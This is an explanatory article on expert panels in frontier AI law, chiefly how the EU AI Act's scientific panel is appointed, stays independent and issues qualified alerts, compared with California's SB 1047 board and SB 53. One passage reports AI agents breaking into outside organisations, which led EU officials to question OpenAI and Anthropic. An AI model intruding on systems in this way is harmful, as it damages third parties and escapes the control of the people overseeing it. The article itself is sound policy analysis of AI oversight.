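# Expert panels with formal escalation powers in frontier AI legislation: the EU scientific panel, California's SB 1047 board and SB 53

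## What does it mean for an expert panel to have formal escalation powers?

Companies that build the most capable AI models mostly run their own tests, judge the results and choose the release date. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union and California have written legislation that puts duties on these companies, and each time they had to decide how much influence outside scientists should have.

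The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who can send the regulator a formal warning about a model. California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047) would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with the power to approve or refuse certain state rules, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later, he signed SB 53, a lighter law with no such board.

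A panel has a formal escalation power when a law lets it bring a concern to a public body and requires that body to respond. Experts can raise concerns without such a law, but nobody has a legal duty to answer them. This was the case in June 2024, when a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter about the risks of advanced AI. Even a formal power can be weak, since the body may be free to respond with a refusal.

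### Why lawmakers want outside experts

One of the reasons is that a developer assessing its own model has a financial interest in the result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 with a passage from that open letter, in which the employees wrote of companies' "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

A second problem would remain even if developers were honest, because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. After the veto, a working group that Newsom had asked for advice published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with independent checks on companies' safety claims, and noted that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. The news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*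 quoted its line that "developers alone are simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". If the tests are immature, two competent teams can examine the same model and disagree, so there is some value in having a second team.

Regulators may not have enough staff to challenge what a company tells them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the EU's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, its model-evaluation unit had 36 staff. Regulators also tend to start from whatever the company has chosen to disclose. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, describes a recent case. After AI agents broke into outside organisations, EU officials judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and formally requested more information. Making that judgement required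 enough expertise to see what was missing. The AI Act's scientific panel is meant to help with this kind of work, and *Recital 151*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives support for monitoring general-purpose models as a main reason for having a panel.

A law can also bring in outsiders through auditors. SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026. SB 53 sets no minimum for outside involvement, but large developers must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments. Auditors, however, work for the companies that pay them and check what their contracts cover. A public panel has no client and can choose what to examine, if the law allows it.

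### Which models the laws cover

Lawmakers in the EU and California aimed at a small class of models. The widest category in the AI Act is the general-purpose AI model. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition, defines this as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many other products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not yet reached the market.

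The Act focuses mostly on a narrower group, general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means a large-scale risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The bar for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that is among the most advanced now can be ordinary in two years.

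Officials cannot determine any of this before they have studied a model, so the Act uses the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, describes training compute as one of several approximations of capability. The count includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning. In a published set of answers, the European Commission put the cost of training a model at this threshold in the tens of millions.

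California uses the term "frontier model", which *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in AGORA's public collection of AI laws, defines as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. SB 1047 used the same threshold and added a cost test of $100 million. SB 53 has no cost test and instead reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates.

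California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, so a model between the two can be subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties without counting as a frontier model in California. SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical peak, would cross the EU threshold in about 28 hours and the Californian threshold in eleven and a half days.

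Crossing a compute threshold triggers duties but does not establish that a model is dangerous, and a model below the threshold may be dangerous too. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and know in advance which rules will apply. Bommasani and colleagues called such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". Their main defect is that they become outdated as better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission may do so on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel. SB 53 has no comparable way to designate an individual model.

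### The public bodies

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. In law, a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states, and the AI Office must keep it informed. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, whose appointment the Commission announced on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

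California's Attorney General is the state's chief law officer and takes developers to court. The Government Operations Agency, part of the state's executive branch, would have written the detailed rules under SB 1047 and housed the Board of Frontier Models. The Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters, receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires from developers.

### Four grades of power

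Advising is the weakest power an expert body can have, because the recipient may ignore the advice. For example, when the EU panel recommends a method for testing models, the AI Office may use another.

The next power is to raise an alert that someone must answer. The EU panel can issue a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a particular model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks from receipt of a complete alert to decide whether to take any measures, but the panel does not control that decision.

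A body with the power to approve or refuse a rule can block it. Under SB 1047, regulations and guidance from the Government Operations Agency would have needed approval from the Board of Frontier Models before taking effect.

The strongest power is to decide a case, with binding consequences for a named company. The Commission has such powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026. They include restricting access to a model and fining its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. None of the three laws gives such a power to an expert panel.

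The grades are not a simple measure of influence. An alert, unlike approval of rules, isn't binding, but it can name a particular model that turns out to be dangerous. A board that only approves rules can't respond to such a model. One body can also hold powers of more than one grade. The European Commission, on its page *AI Scientific Panel*, calls the panel an "expert advisory body", which is accurate for most of its work but omits the legal weight of an alert.

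### Who has the final say, and over what

A body has the final say on a disputed question if no other body in the same procedure, except a court, can reopen its decision. Arguments about whether experts should have the final say over AI often treat three decisions as one, though a different body can make each.

All three laws let the developer make the first decision about whether to release a model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, but does not need permission to deploy it. SB 1047 would have forbidden release where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a term for mass casualties and damage on a similar scale. The developer would still have assessed that risk first, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to intervene. In the EU, the Commission can restrict a model after release, so the developer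 does not have the final say.

Even when a warning is correct and well argued, the regulator may decide not to act because it finds the evidence too thin or other cases more urgent. In the EU, the Commission makes this decision. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can bring the civil action that leads to a penalty.

Finally, the laws differ in who sets the rules, including the compute thresholds. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. SB 1047 would have had the Government Operations Agency revise California's threshold every year, subject to the board's approval. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes and the Legislature decides whether to make them.

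The board proposed in California's vetoed SB 1047 and the EU panel have very different powers. The board could have blocked some of the rules but would have had no part in the other two decisions. The EU panel doesn't have the final say on any of the three, but the regulator must hear from it when deciding whether to act.

### Five questions to ask of each law

Five plain questions help to establish who can do what under these laws. Words such as "independent", "expert" and "oversight" appear in all the debates about the laws but give little of this information.

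1. Who may start the process? Members of the EU panel may begin preparing an alert on their own initiative. The Board of Frontier Models would have had to wait for the agency to send it a draft.

2. By what vote? A high bar protects companies from the alarm of a few members, and can also hold up a warning that most specialists in the relevant field would support. An EU alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 when all 60 seats are filled.

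3. What must the recipient do? The duty may be to read the warning, to reach a decision on it, to give reasons or to take a particular step. *Article 90* in the European Commission's edition of the Act provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The duty to reach a decision comes from the later implementing regulation.

4. By when? It matters whose deadline it is. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while the Office of Emergency Services must review the reports but has no date by which to do it.

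5. Who can overrule the result? The answer may be a superior body, a court or the legislature. It may also be the recipient of the warning, as in the EU, where the AI Office can close an alert that a majority of the panel voted to send.

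## Who sits on the EU scientific panel, and how independent is it?

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to select members for their expertise in AI and their independence from "providers", the Act's term for those who develop AI systems or models and put them on the market. The Commission's implementing regulation of March 2025 limits the panel to 60 members, who serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew.

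Members with close ties to developers might hold back a warning about a developer's model, and those who depend on the Commission might hold back one it would rather not receive. The rules on appointment, pay and dismissal affect both risks.

### How the Commission chose the members

The call for candidates ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight fields listed in the Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). These included testing what models can do, assessing risks, protecting models from theft and measuring training compute.

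Zenner (2025) reported in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that hundreds of people applied to join the panel. Kai Zenner advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the negotiations over the AI Act. The appointments followed on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The selection rules call for one to three nationals from each EU member state and each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Together, nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. Zenner wrote that member states, which had to approve the regulation, had pressed the Commission to include the quotas. Zenner also doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply a specialist in advanced AI. The Commission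 could have left a country out if it had no qualified applicant, or if the quota would have left gaps in the panel's expertise.

The European Commission's list of panel members includes nationals of all 27 EU member states, Iceland and Norway. Liechtenstein is the only EEA country without a member. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three members each. Nationals of EU or EEA countries hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum. Of the other 11 members, two each come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

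The quotas are based on nationality, so the Commission could recruit from institutions outside the EU. Mantas Mazeika, one of two Lithuanians, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026). Some non-EU nationals on the panel work at institutions in the EU. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who are listed as nationals of Egypt, Ukraine and China.

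Most members work in academia, and the others in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Ten members, a sixth of the panel, belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). The University of Cambridge reported that three members are at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and two more used to be. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is one of the three. The vice-chair is Nicolas Moës.

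### Independence from developers

Under the European Commission's regulation, a member may not be employed by a provider during the term, or have a contractual relationship with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The Commission's call for candidates omitted that qualification and ruled out any contract, but the regulation is the binding law. Some qualification is sensible, because a literal reading of the call would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription. However, it leaves the Commission to judge which contracts matter.

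The Commission's draft regulation was stricter on conflicts of interest than the final version. *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, quotes the draft as barring experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider and listing "absence of conflict of interest" among the selection criteria. Neither phrase is in the final version. The ICCL wanted to go further than the draft and make anyone who declared a conflict ineligible. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the final version differed significantly from the draft on conflicts of interest and other sensitive matters.

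The final regulation does not expressly forbid panel members from owning shares in an AI company. Members must declare any holding that could reasonably be seen as compromising their independence, and the Commission then decides whether it is a conflict of interest.

On the declaration form that the European Commission attached to the call, applicants had to list relevant employment, consultancy and unpaid posts over the previous five years, along with seats on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies. They had to declare research support that they or their institution had received, investments above €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the field, patents, and expert testimony given for others. They also had to declare any interests of a spouse, parent or child that could appear to undermine their independence.

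Commission staff reviewed the applicants' answers. A "yes" to a question did not by itself disqualify an applicant, but if staff found a conflict, they could reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions. A restricted member may have to stay out of certain meetings, take no part in drafting an opinion, or abstain from a vote.

The Commission publishes the members' declarations and biographies in a PDF on the panel's page, though under the terms of the call it takes technical steps to keep the declarations out of search results. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish its conclusions about the declarations, so the public can learn that a member has a tie to a developer without learning whether the Commission considered it a problem.

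### Members who test models for developers

The rules are hardest to apply to people from organisations that evaluate models for the companies that make them. Marius Hobbhahn, a German member of the panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Such organisations have some of the most relevant experience, but they rely on developers for access to models and sometimes for income.

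The ban on contracts applies to the individual expert. If an evaluation company signs a contract with a developer, the company's employees are not parties to it, so on a plain reading the ban does not cover them. It could cover a freelance consultant who does the same testing under a personal contract. This distinction is odd, since an employee whose organisation depends on one large client may have more to lose than a freelancer with many clients.

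The declaration form partly closes this gap. A member from an evaluation organisation must declare the job and any support the organisation received from companies in the field over the previous five years, including non-monetary support, which seems to cover free access to a model. The form also covers past employment, which the ban does not. Miles Brundage, an American member, left OpenAI in 2024, well within the five-year period. For all these members, the safeguard in practice is how the Commission judges what they declare.

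Before the panel existed, people already disagreed about whether that would be good enough. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that conflicts of interest must be eliminated because they cannot be managed. They wrote that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. They also warned that a provider could challenge a decision in court on the ground that the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited a pharmaceuticals case in March 2024 in which such a challenge had succeeded. They thought the Commission could easily find excellent experts without conflicts, because it and the member states already fund the best academics.

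Zenner thought almost the opposite, that some ties to industry were tolerable as long as enough members had none and the panel was impartial as a group. Zenner believed an effective panel needed independent evaluators with direct experience of finding risks in models. The best people in the field often have some contact with industry through research grants, testing contracts or policy work.

Zenner's argument works best for decisions that the whole panel takes. Most of the 60 members are academics, and although the ICCL pointed out that academics may have ties too, a few people with ties to one developer cannot win a vote on their own. The argument is weaker for drafting, because the Commission can give a task to a rapporteur and two contributors, and one conflicted person among those three can affect what the other 57 members read. The regulation requires the Commission to consider possible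 conflicts when it makes these appointments. The ICCL had objected to similar wording in the draft, reasoning that if the Commission had selected people without conflicts, there would be none left to consider.

Excluding members from a vote makes an alert harder to pass, because the majority is counted over all members and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The members most likely to have to abstain on a model include those who have tested it and know it best.

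### Independence from the Commission

The Commission, which decides how to respond to the panel's alerts, also controls most of the panel's working conditions.

The European Commission selects the members and decides in mid-2028 whether to renew their terms. Its regulation contains no criteria for renewal, so a member who hopes for a second term has some reason to stay on good terms with the Commission. Dismissal is harder, since the regulation allows it when a member resigns or no longer meets the conditions on independence and confidentiality, and sending an unwelcome alert is not a ground. The Commission's call includes a looser ground, under which the Commission may also dismiss members "no longer capable of contributing effectively to the group’s deliberations". Replacements normally come from a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria but did not get a place.

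The Commission also appoints the chair and vice-chair, after the panel recommends candidates by simple majority. The members put forward Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) referred to them by those titles in November. The regulation does not expressly oblige the Commission to accept the panel's choice. The chair has some influence, because the Commission must consult the chair before it assigns members to tasks.

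The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat checks members for conflicts of interest, monitors whether the panel follows its procedures and handles requests for help from national authorities. The panel needs this support because its members are part-time experts spread over dozens of institutions. But the arrangement also means that the AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, helps to run the panel.

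Members have no salary, and the Commission pays them only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. It can reimburse travel for other panel work. Members who start preparing an alert on their own initiative are therefore unpaid and take the time from their other work. An alert has to be well reasoned, which could take weeks for a complicated model.

If members were paid for each alert, companies could say that the panel had a financial motive for raising alarms. Most members also have other jobs, so they don't need the Commission's money to live on. But paying only for requested work pulls the panel's limited hours towards questions the AI Office already has in mind, and outside experts are valuable partly because they may notice something else. The regulation does not provide for a flat annual fee, which would avoid both problems.

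The Commission can also hire a panel member to evaluate a model under a separate article of the Act. It must then consider whether the job could affect the member's impartiality in any task they are already doing for the panel, and if so, reassign that task.

### The rules of procedure

The panel's rules of procedure set many practical details, including task deadlines and how members vote. The rules may allow a "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. The panel may also add more specific steps for issuing alerts.

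The members adopt these rules by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with its agreement. The AI Office is half of the secretariat, so it helps draft the rules and can block a version it opposes.

The European Commission's regulation requires the panel's rules to be published on a Commission website, but no adopted version appears to be public. The Commission's page for the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, links to the members' declarations but not to any rules. The Commission's account of the November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, doesn't mention their adoption either. By contrast, the AI Board's rules are public, under its full name, the European Artificial Intelligence Board. Uuk reported that the Advisory Forum, which represents industry, civil society and academia and was appointed on the same day as the panel, adopted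 its own rules on 16 November.

The panel can probably issue an alert without the missing rules, because the regulation itself sets the required majority and the alert's minimum content. But without those rules, outsiders cannot tell how a vote would run or how much time members would get to read a draft.

### What members can do without permission

Members do have some firm legal protection. They sit in a personal capacity and do not represent their employer or country. Article 68 of the Act (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website) says they "shall neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" on panel work. That includes the Commission, so an official who told a member to drop an alert would be asking the member to break the law.

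The most useful protection is the right to start an alert without being asked. The European Commission's regulation extends this right to the panel's other tasks, and members may use it "at any time", without waiting to be appointed rapporteur. If three members want a public hearing with outside parties to gather evidence, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one, and the conclusions must be published.

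The AI Office and the panel have so far set the agenda for the panel's ordinary work together. At the November meeting, the AI Office presented the priorities on which it wanted scientific input and invited members to suggest further topics "for discussion with the AI Office". Members can prepare an alert without first discussing it with the AI Office, but enough of their colleagues must vote for it.

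## How does the panel issue a qualified alert?

Panel members who want to issue an alert about a model must base it on one of two legal grounds, explain their reasons in writing and win the votes of more than half the panel. Getting evidence is likely to be the hardest part, because the company behind the model usually holds the most useful documents.

### The two grounds

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk.

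The concrete-risk ground covers any general-purpose model, including one trained with far less than 10^25 operations. Article 90 does not define its terms, but "concrete" and "identifiable" seem to exclude a general worry that models are becoming too capable. A warning that a named model gives usable help with attacks on power grids would probably qualify. "Union level" presumably excludes harm confined to one firm or town. This requirement is fairly easy to meet for most widely used models, since people across the EU can use them online.

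The Article 51 ground is about classification, and a model can meet it without posing any particular danger. Its purpose, according to *Recital 113* in Mishcon de Reya's edition, is to alert the AI Office to models that may belong in the systemic-risk class, including those whose provider failed to notify the Commission. Sometimes a panel member could spot such a model by estimating its training compute from figures in a press release. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.8 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold.

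For models below the threshold, the wording is circular, because the alert is supposed to prompt the Commission to designate the model, but such a model normally meets the conditions of Article 51 only once the Commission has designated it. The European Commission's *Recital 163* has a more sensible version, in which the panel suspects that a model meets the criteria that "would lead to a classification". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, those criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act and include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users.

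Lawyers also disagree about what Article 51 requires. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and pose a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. If that is right, an alert that shows only a large amount of training compute is incomplete because it doesn't establish systemic risk. Members could avoid this objection by describing the risk as well as the capability.

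Both grounds apply only to general-purpose models, which may leave out some specialised models that worry scientists. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses ESM3, a protein biology model whose status is unclear because the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include a language requirement. The paper proposes that the Commission either read "generality" more broadly and then designate ESM3 as having systemic risk, or revise the guidelines, which are not binding. Until the Commission does one of these, a panel that sent an alert about ESM3 would first have to argue that the rules cover the model. The panel could instead give the AI Office ordinary advice on classification, but the AI Office would not be required to make a decision on it.

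### How strong must the suspicion be?

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel does not have to prove that a risk exists, or even that it is more likely than not. Article 93 of the Act sets a higher standard, under which the Commission can request that a provider mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An alert comes much earlier. The European Commission's recital describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", so it would make little sense to require an investigation's findings before the panel could issue an alert.

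The standard still requires a reason that members can write down and others can check, so a member's bad feeling about a company's safety culture would not be enough. Suppose a university team reports that, in a small experiment nobody has repeated, a model helped untrained volunteers with one step in producing a pathogen. That would probably be a reason to suspect a concrete risk, although most scientists would want a second experiment before believing the result.

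Lawmakers had settled on this wording by early 2024. The version that member states' representatives endorsed that February numbered the alert provision *Article 68h*, with the same phrase and nearly the same two grounds.

Panel members can be quite uncertain, as long as they are specific about what they suspect. They also have some discretion, because Article 90 provides that the panel "may" send an alert. A member could accept that there is reason to suspect a risk and still vote against an alert, perhaps because the AI Office is already investigating.

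### What an alert must contain

Article 90 requires every alert to be "duly reasoned". The alert must name the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts, explain the panel's reasons, and provide any other information the panel considers relevant. That can include information members have gathered on their own initiative.

The panel does not have to run its own tests, estimate the probability of harm or propose a remedy, and neither Article 90 nor the implementing regulation requires it to hear the provider first. However, an alert with little detail may delay the response, because the AI Office can ask for more information and its two-week deadline starts only once the alert is complete.

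The list contains a drafting error. It refers to the provider of the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk concerned", as if every alert were about a model already in that class. A company could therefore argue that an alert about an unclassified model is invalid. The argument is weak, since the Article 51 ground exists largely to find unclassified models, but the panel would be wise to address it in its reasons.

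### The vote

The European Commission's implementing regulation bases the simple majority on the panel's total membership, so a full panel needs 31 votes in favour regardless of how many members vote. If 45 members voted and split 30 to 15, the alert would fail even though two-thirds of the voters supported it. Vacancies lower the threshold, so a panel of 56 would need 29 votes.

Members from outside the EU and the European Economic Area (EEA) hold 11 seats, so any group of 31 must include at least 20 EU or EEA nationals. The panel's EU and EEA members could also pass an alert without any outside votes.

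The Commission's draft set a higher voting threshold than the final text, requiring a "qualified majority" of members. That usually means a fixed share above one half, and a two-thirds rule would have required 40 votes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted implementing regulation on establishment of a scientific panel*, the Commission published the draft on 18 October 2024, took comments until 15 November and adopted the final text on 7 March 2025.

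The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, objected in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that this bar was unnecessarily high, because an alert does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class. It warned that deadlock and long deliberation could cause the panel to miss important risks as the technology advanced. It also appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act on a serious possible harm before the proof is complete.

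Other comments on the draft did not address the threshold. AAE (2024), the association of Europe's actuaries, thought the alert process was well defined but asked whether the panel could issue ordinary opinions without the AI Office's review. The ICCL pointed out that the draft set no deadline for the AI Office to deal with the panel's requests, and it wanted the Commission to publish the decisions on them with reasons. The final text sets two-week deadlines but does not require the decisions to be published.

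In the final regulation the Commission lowered the threshold to a simple majority. In a recital, it justifies requiring a majority by the "relevance and possible implications" of an alert for the provider. That is a reason to prevent a handful of members from sending an alert, but it would support a two-thirds rule equally well. The Commission does not explain the change in the recitals. The best reason for it seems to be the institute's first argument. The AI Office decides how to respond to an alert and can close it, so a mistaken alert does much less harm than a mistaken restriction on a model.

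The final rule is also stricter than it looks. If 46 members took part, a respectable turnout for a part-time panel, the 31 votes needed would be about two-thirds of them. Only a few of the 60 members specialise in any one danger, so those who want an alert will have to interest colleagues in subjects far from their own.

The majority needed for an alert, and whether silence can count towards it, depend on the panel's rules of procedure. The regulation requires "at least" a simple majority and lets the panel add more specific procedures for alerts. It is doubtful that a higher threshold counts as a procedure, but the wording does not clearly forbid one. The rules must also cover voting by silence procedure, in which members who do not reply are counted as agreeing. In an ordinary vote, not replying would instead help to defeat the alert. If the panel could use the silence procedure for alerts,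 a company would have an obvious ground for complaint, because the regulation requires a decision by a majority of members and some of that majority might never have read the file.

### Sending, correcting and withdrawing an alert

The panel sends an approved alert and its supporting evidence through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide. The panel can use the same interface to correct, modify or withdraw an alert.

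The panel can revise or withdraw an alert if a company fixes the problem or a second experiment fails to reproduce the first result. This makes it easier to send an early warning, because members who might hesitate to sign a permanent accusation may be more willing to vote for a warning they can revise.

The regulation does not specify who may make these changes. Correcting a misspelt name should not need 31 votes, but withdrawing an alert reverses a majority decision, and a large modification could turn the alert into a warning that the majority never approved. It would be reasonable to require a new vote for withdrawals and large modifications, and the rules of procedure are the natural place for that requirement.

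The public may never see the alert. The regulation lists what the secretariat must publish, including the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but alerts are not on the list. The Future of Life Institute had asked the Commission to publish alerts without identifying the model or its provider. That might have worked for a warning about a common weakness, but a warning about the most capable model on the market would be hard to anonymize.

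### Evidence that any member can gather

Members can start with public sources such as companies' safety reports, academic papers, news of incidents, and leaked or published figures on training. They can also test models that are on the market. This evidence may be enough to estimate training compute or to show that a model answers dangerous questions. There is less public evidence about how a company trained the model, the results of its private tests, and how an unreleased version behaves. Members who have tested models for developers may know some of this, but their confidentiality agreements could prevent them from sharing it.

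The panel can also gather evidence through hearings, which three members can request and the chair can decline. The regulation calls these hearings "thematic", which suggests that they cover a subject such as cyberattacks rather than a single company's product, though evidence about one product could still come up. Because the Commission must publish who took part, a hearing is a poor place for an employee to disclose a secret, and a company could learn from it that an alert is coming.

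The Future of Life Institute wanted the panel to be required to consult civil society, academia and industry when it prepared an alert, but the Commission left hearings optional. Mandatory consultation might have caught some errors, but it would also have slowed urgent alerts, and the institute had itself argued for a lower voting threshold partly for the sake of speed.

### Asking for a company's documents

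The panel cannot order a company to hand over anything, so it has to ask the Commission to do so through a request for assistance. The Commission's regulation sets out the following steps for these requests.

1. A rapporteur obtains the authorisation of at least one third of the panel's members, which is 20 when all seats are filled.
2. The rapporteur writes the request, naming the contributors and the purpose. It must show that a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from doing the task, and that the panel is asking for no more than it needs in amount, scope, detail and type.
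3. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets and confidential business information. It has two weeks from receiving the complete request.
4. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a formal request for information, which the Commission sends to the provider. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.
5. Before seeing the reply, the rapporteur declares that the panel will use it only for the stated purpose and describes how it will keep the material confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.

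It makes sense that requesting documents takes only 20 votes when an alert takes 31. Members often need documents to find out whether their suspicion is right, and the lower threshold lets a sizeable minority ask for evidence that might persuade the rest.

The two weeks cover only the AI Office's part. If the AI Office asks the rapporteur for further details, the two weeks start only when it receives them, and the company then needs time to reply. If a model is already causing harm, members may do better to send an alert based on public evidence and let the AI Office collect the documents.

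The regulation gives the panel no way to appeal a refusal, but the AI Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it has received and its decisions, so member states' representatives will hear of repeated refusals.

The low standard for an alert also makes it harder for the panel to show that a request for documents is necessary. If public evidence already gives members reason to suspect a risk, the AI Office can reply that they don't need the documents to send an alert. If the evidence is too weak for that, the request can look like a search for something to suspect. The panel's best answer is probably that an alert has to be concrete and well reasoned, and that it may need the company's own test results to meet that requirement. How much access the panel gets will depend on how generously the AI Office interprets "necessary".

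### Voting on documents that most members have not read

Only the rapporteur and the contributors may see what the company sends, and only for a limited time. The regulation provides for two contributors, so three of the panel's 60 members would normally read the documents. Even if all three voted for the alert, 28 of the 31 votes needed would have to come from members who had not read the documents.

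Those members would rely on the rapporteur's account, and the regulation does not settle how much the rapporteur may tell them. A general statement, such as that the company's own tests support the concern, is probably safe, but a detailed summary could disclose the information that the access rules protect. The draft alert raises the same problem, since a text that quotes the documents could not easily go to all 60 members for a vote. The panel might have to vote on a shorter version and send the AI Office a fuller one.

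Expert committees often rely on a few members who have studied a file, and the panel has good reasons to do the same. The documents could contain a company's security arrangements or details of a dangerous capability, and they are harder to protect against theft if sixty people at dozens of institutions have them instead of three people. Companies might also resist requests more if they expected the whole panel to read the reply.

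The ICCL thought the Commission had put too much weight on business secrets. Panel members already owe a duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties, and the ICCL argued that this was enough to justify giving them the information they needed. It asked the Commission to delete the references to trade secrets from the articles on requests, but the final text keeps them. A secure reading room for every member who intends to vote would have partly addressed both sides' concerns, but the regulation does not provide for one.

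The restriction does less harm once the panel has sent the alert, because the AI Office already holds the documents and can check the rapporteur's account against them. The Office could also act on the documents without an alert. In such a case, an alert adds outside experts' judgement of what the documents mean, but most of the experts who voted for it would have based that judgement on the rapporteur's account.

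Members can also influence evidence-gathering informally. In autumn 2026 the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, as the European Commission reported in November. This route doesn't require authorisation by 20 members, but it gives the panel no right to read the answers, because the regulation's access rules cover only documents that the Commission obtained after a request for assistance.

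### Members who start an alert may lack a rapporteur

Panel members can start an alert themselves, but only a rapporteur can request documents, and members cannot appoint one. Under Article 7 of the European Commission's regulation, the Commission may, but need not, appoint a rapporteur for a task, and the sentence on members' own alerts does not mention a rapporteur. Article 15 allows only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat to request assistance, although Article 7 gives the power of appointment to the Commission.

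Some of this confusion may come from changes to the draft. As AAE quoted it, the draft's Article 7 covered "recommendations, opinions, or qualified alerts" together, and in the Future of Life Institute's marked-up copy, the secretariat could appoint a rapporteur to prepare any of them. In the final text, alerts instead appear in the sentence about members acting on their own initiative.

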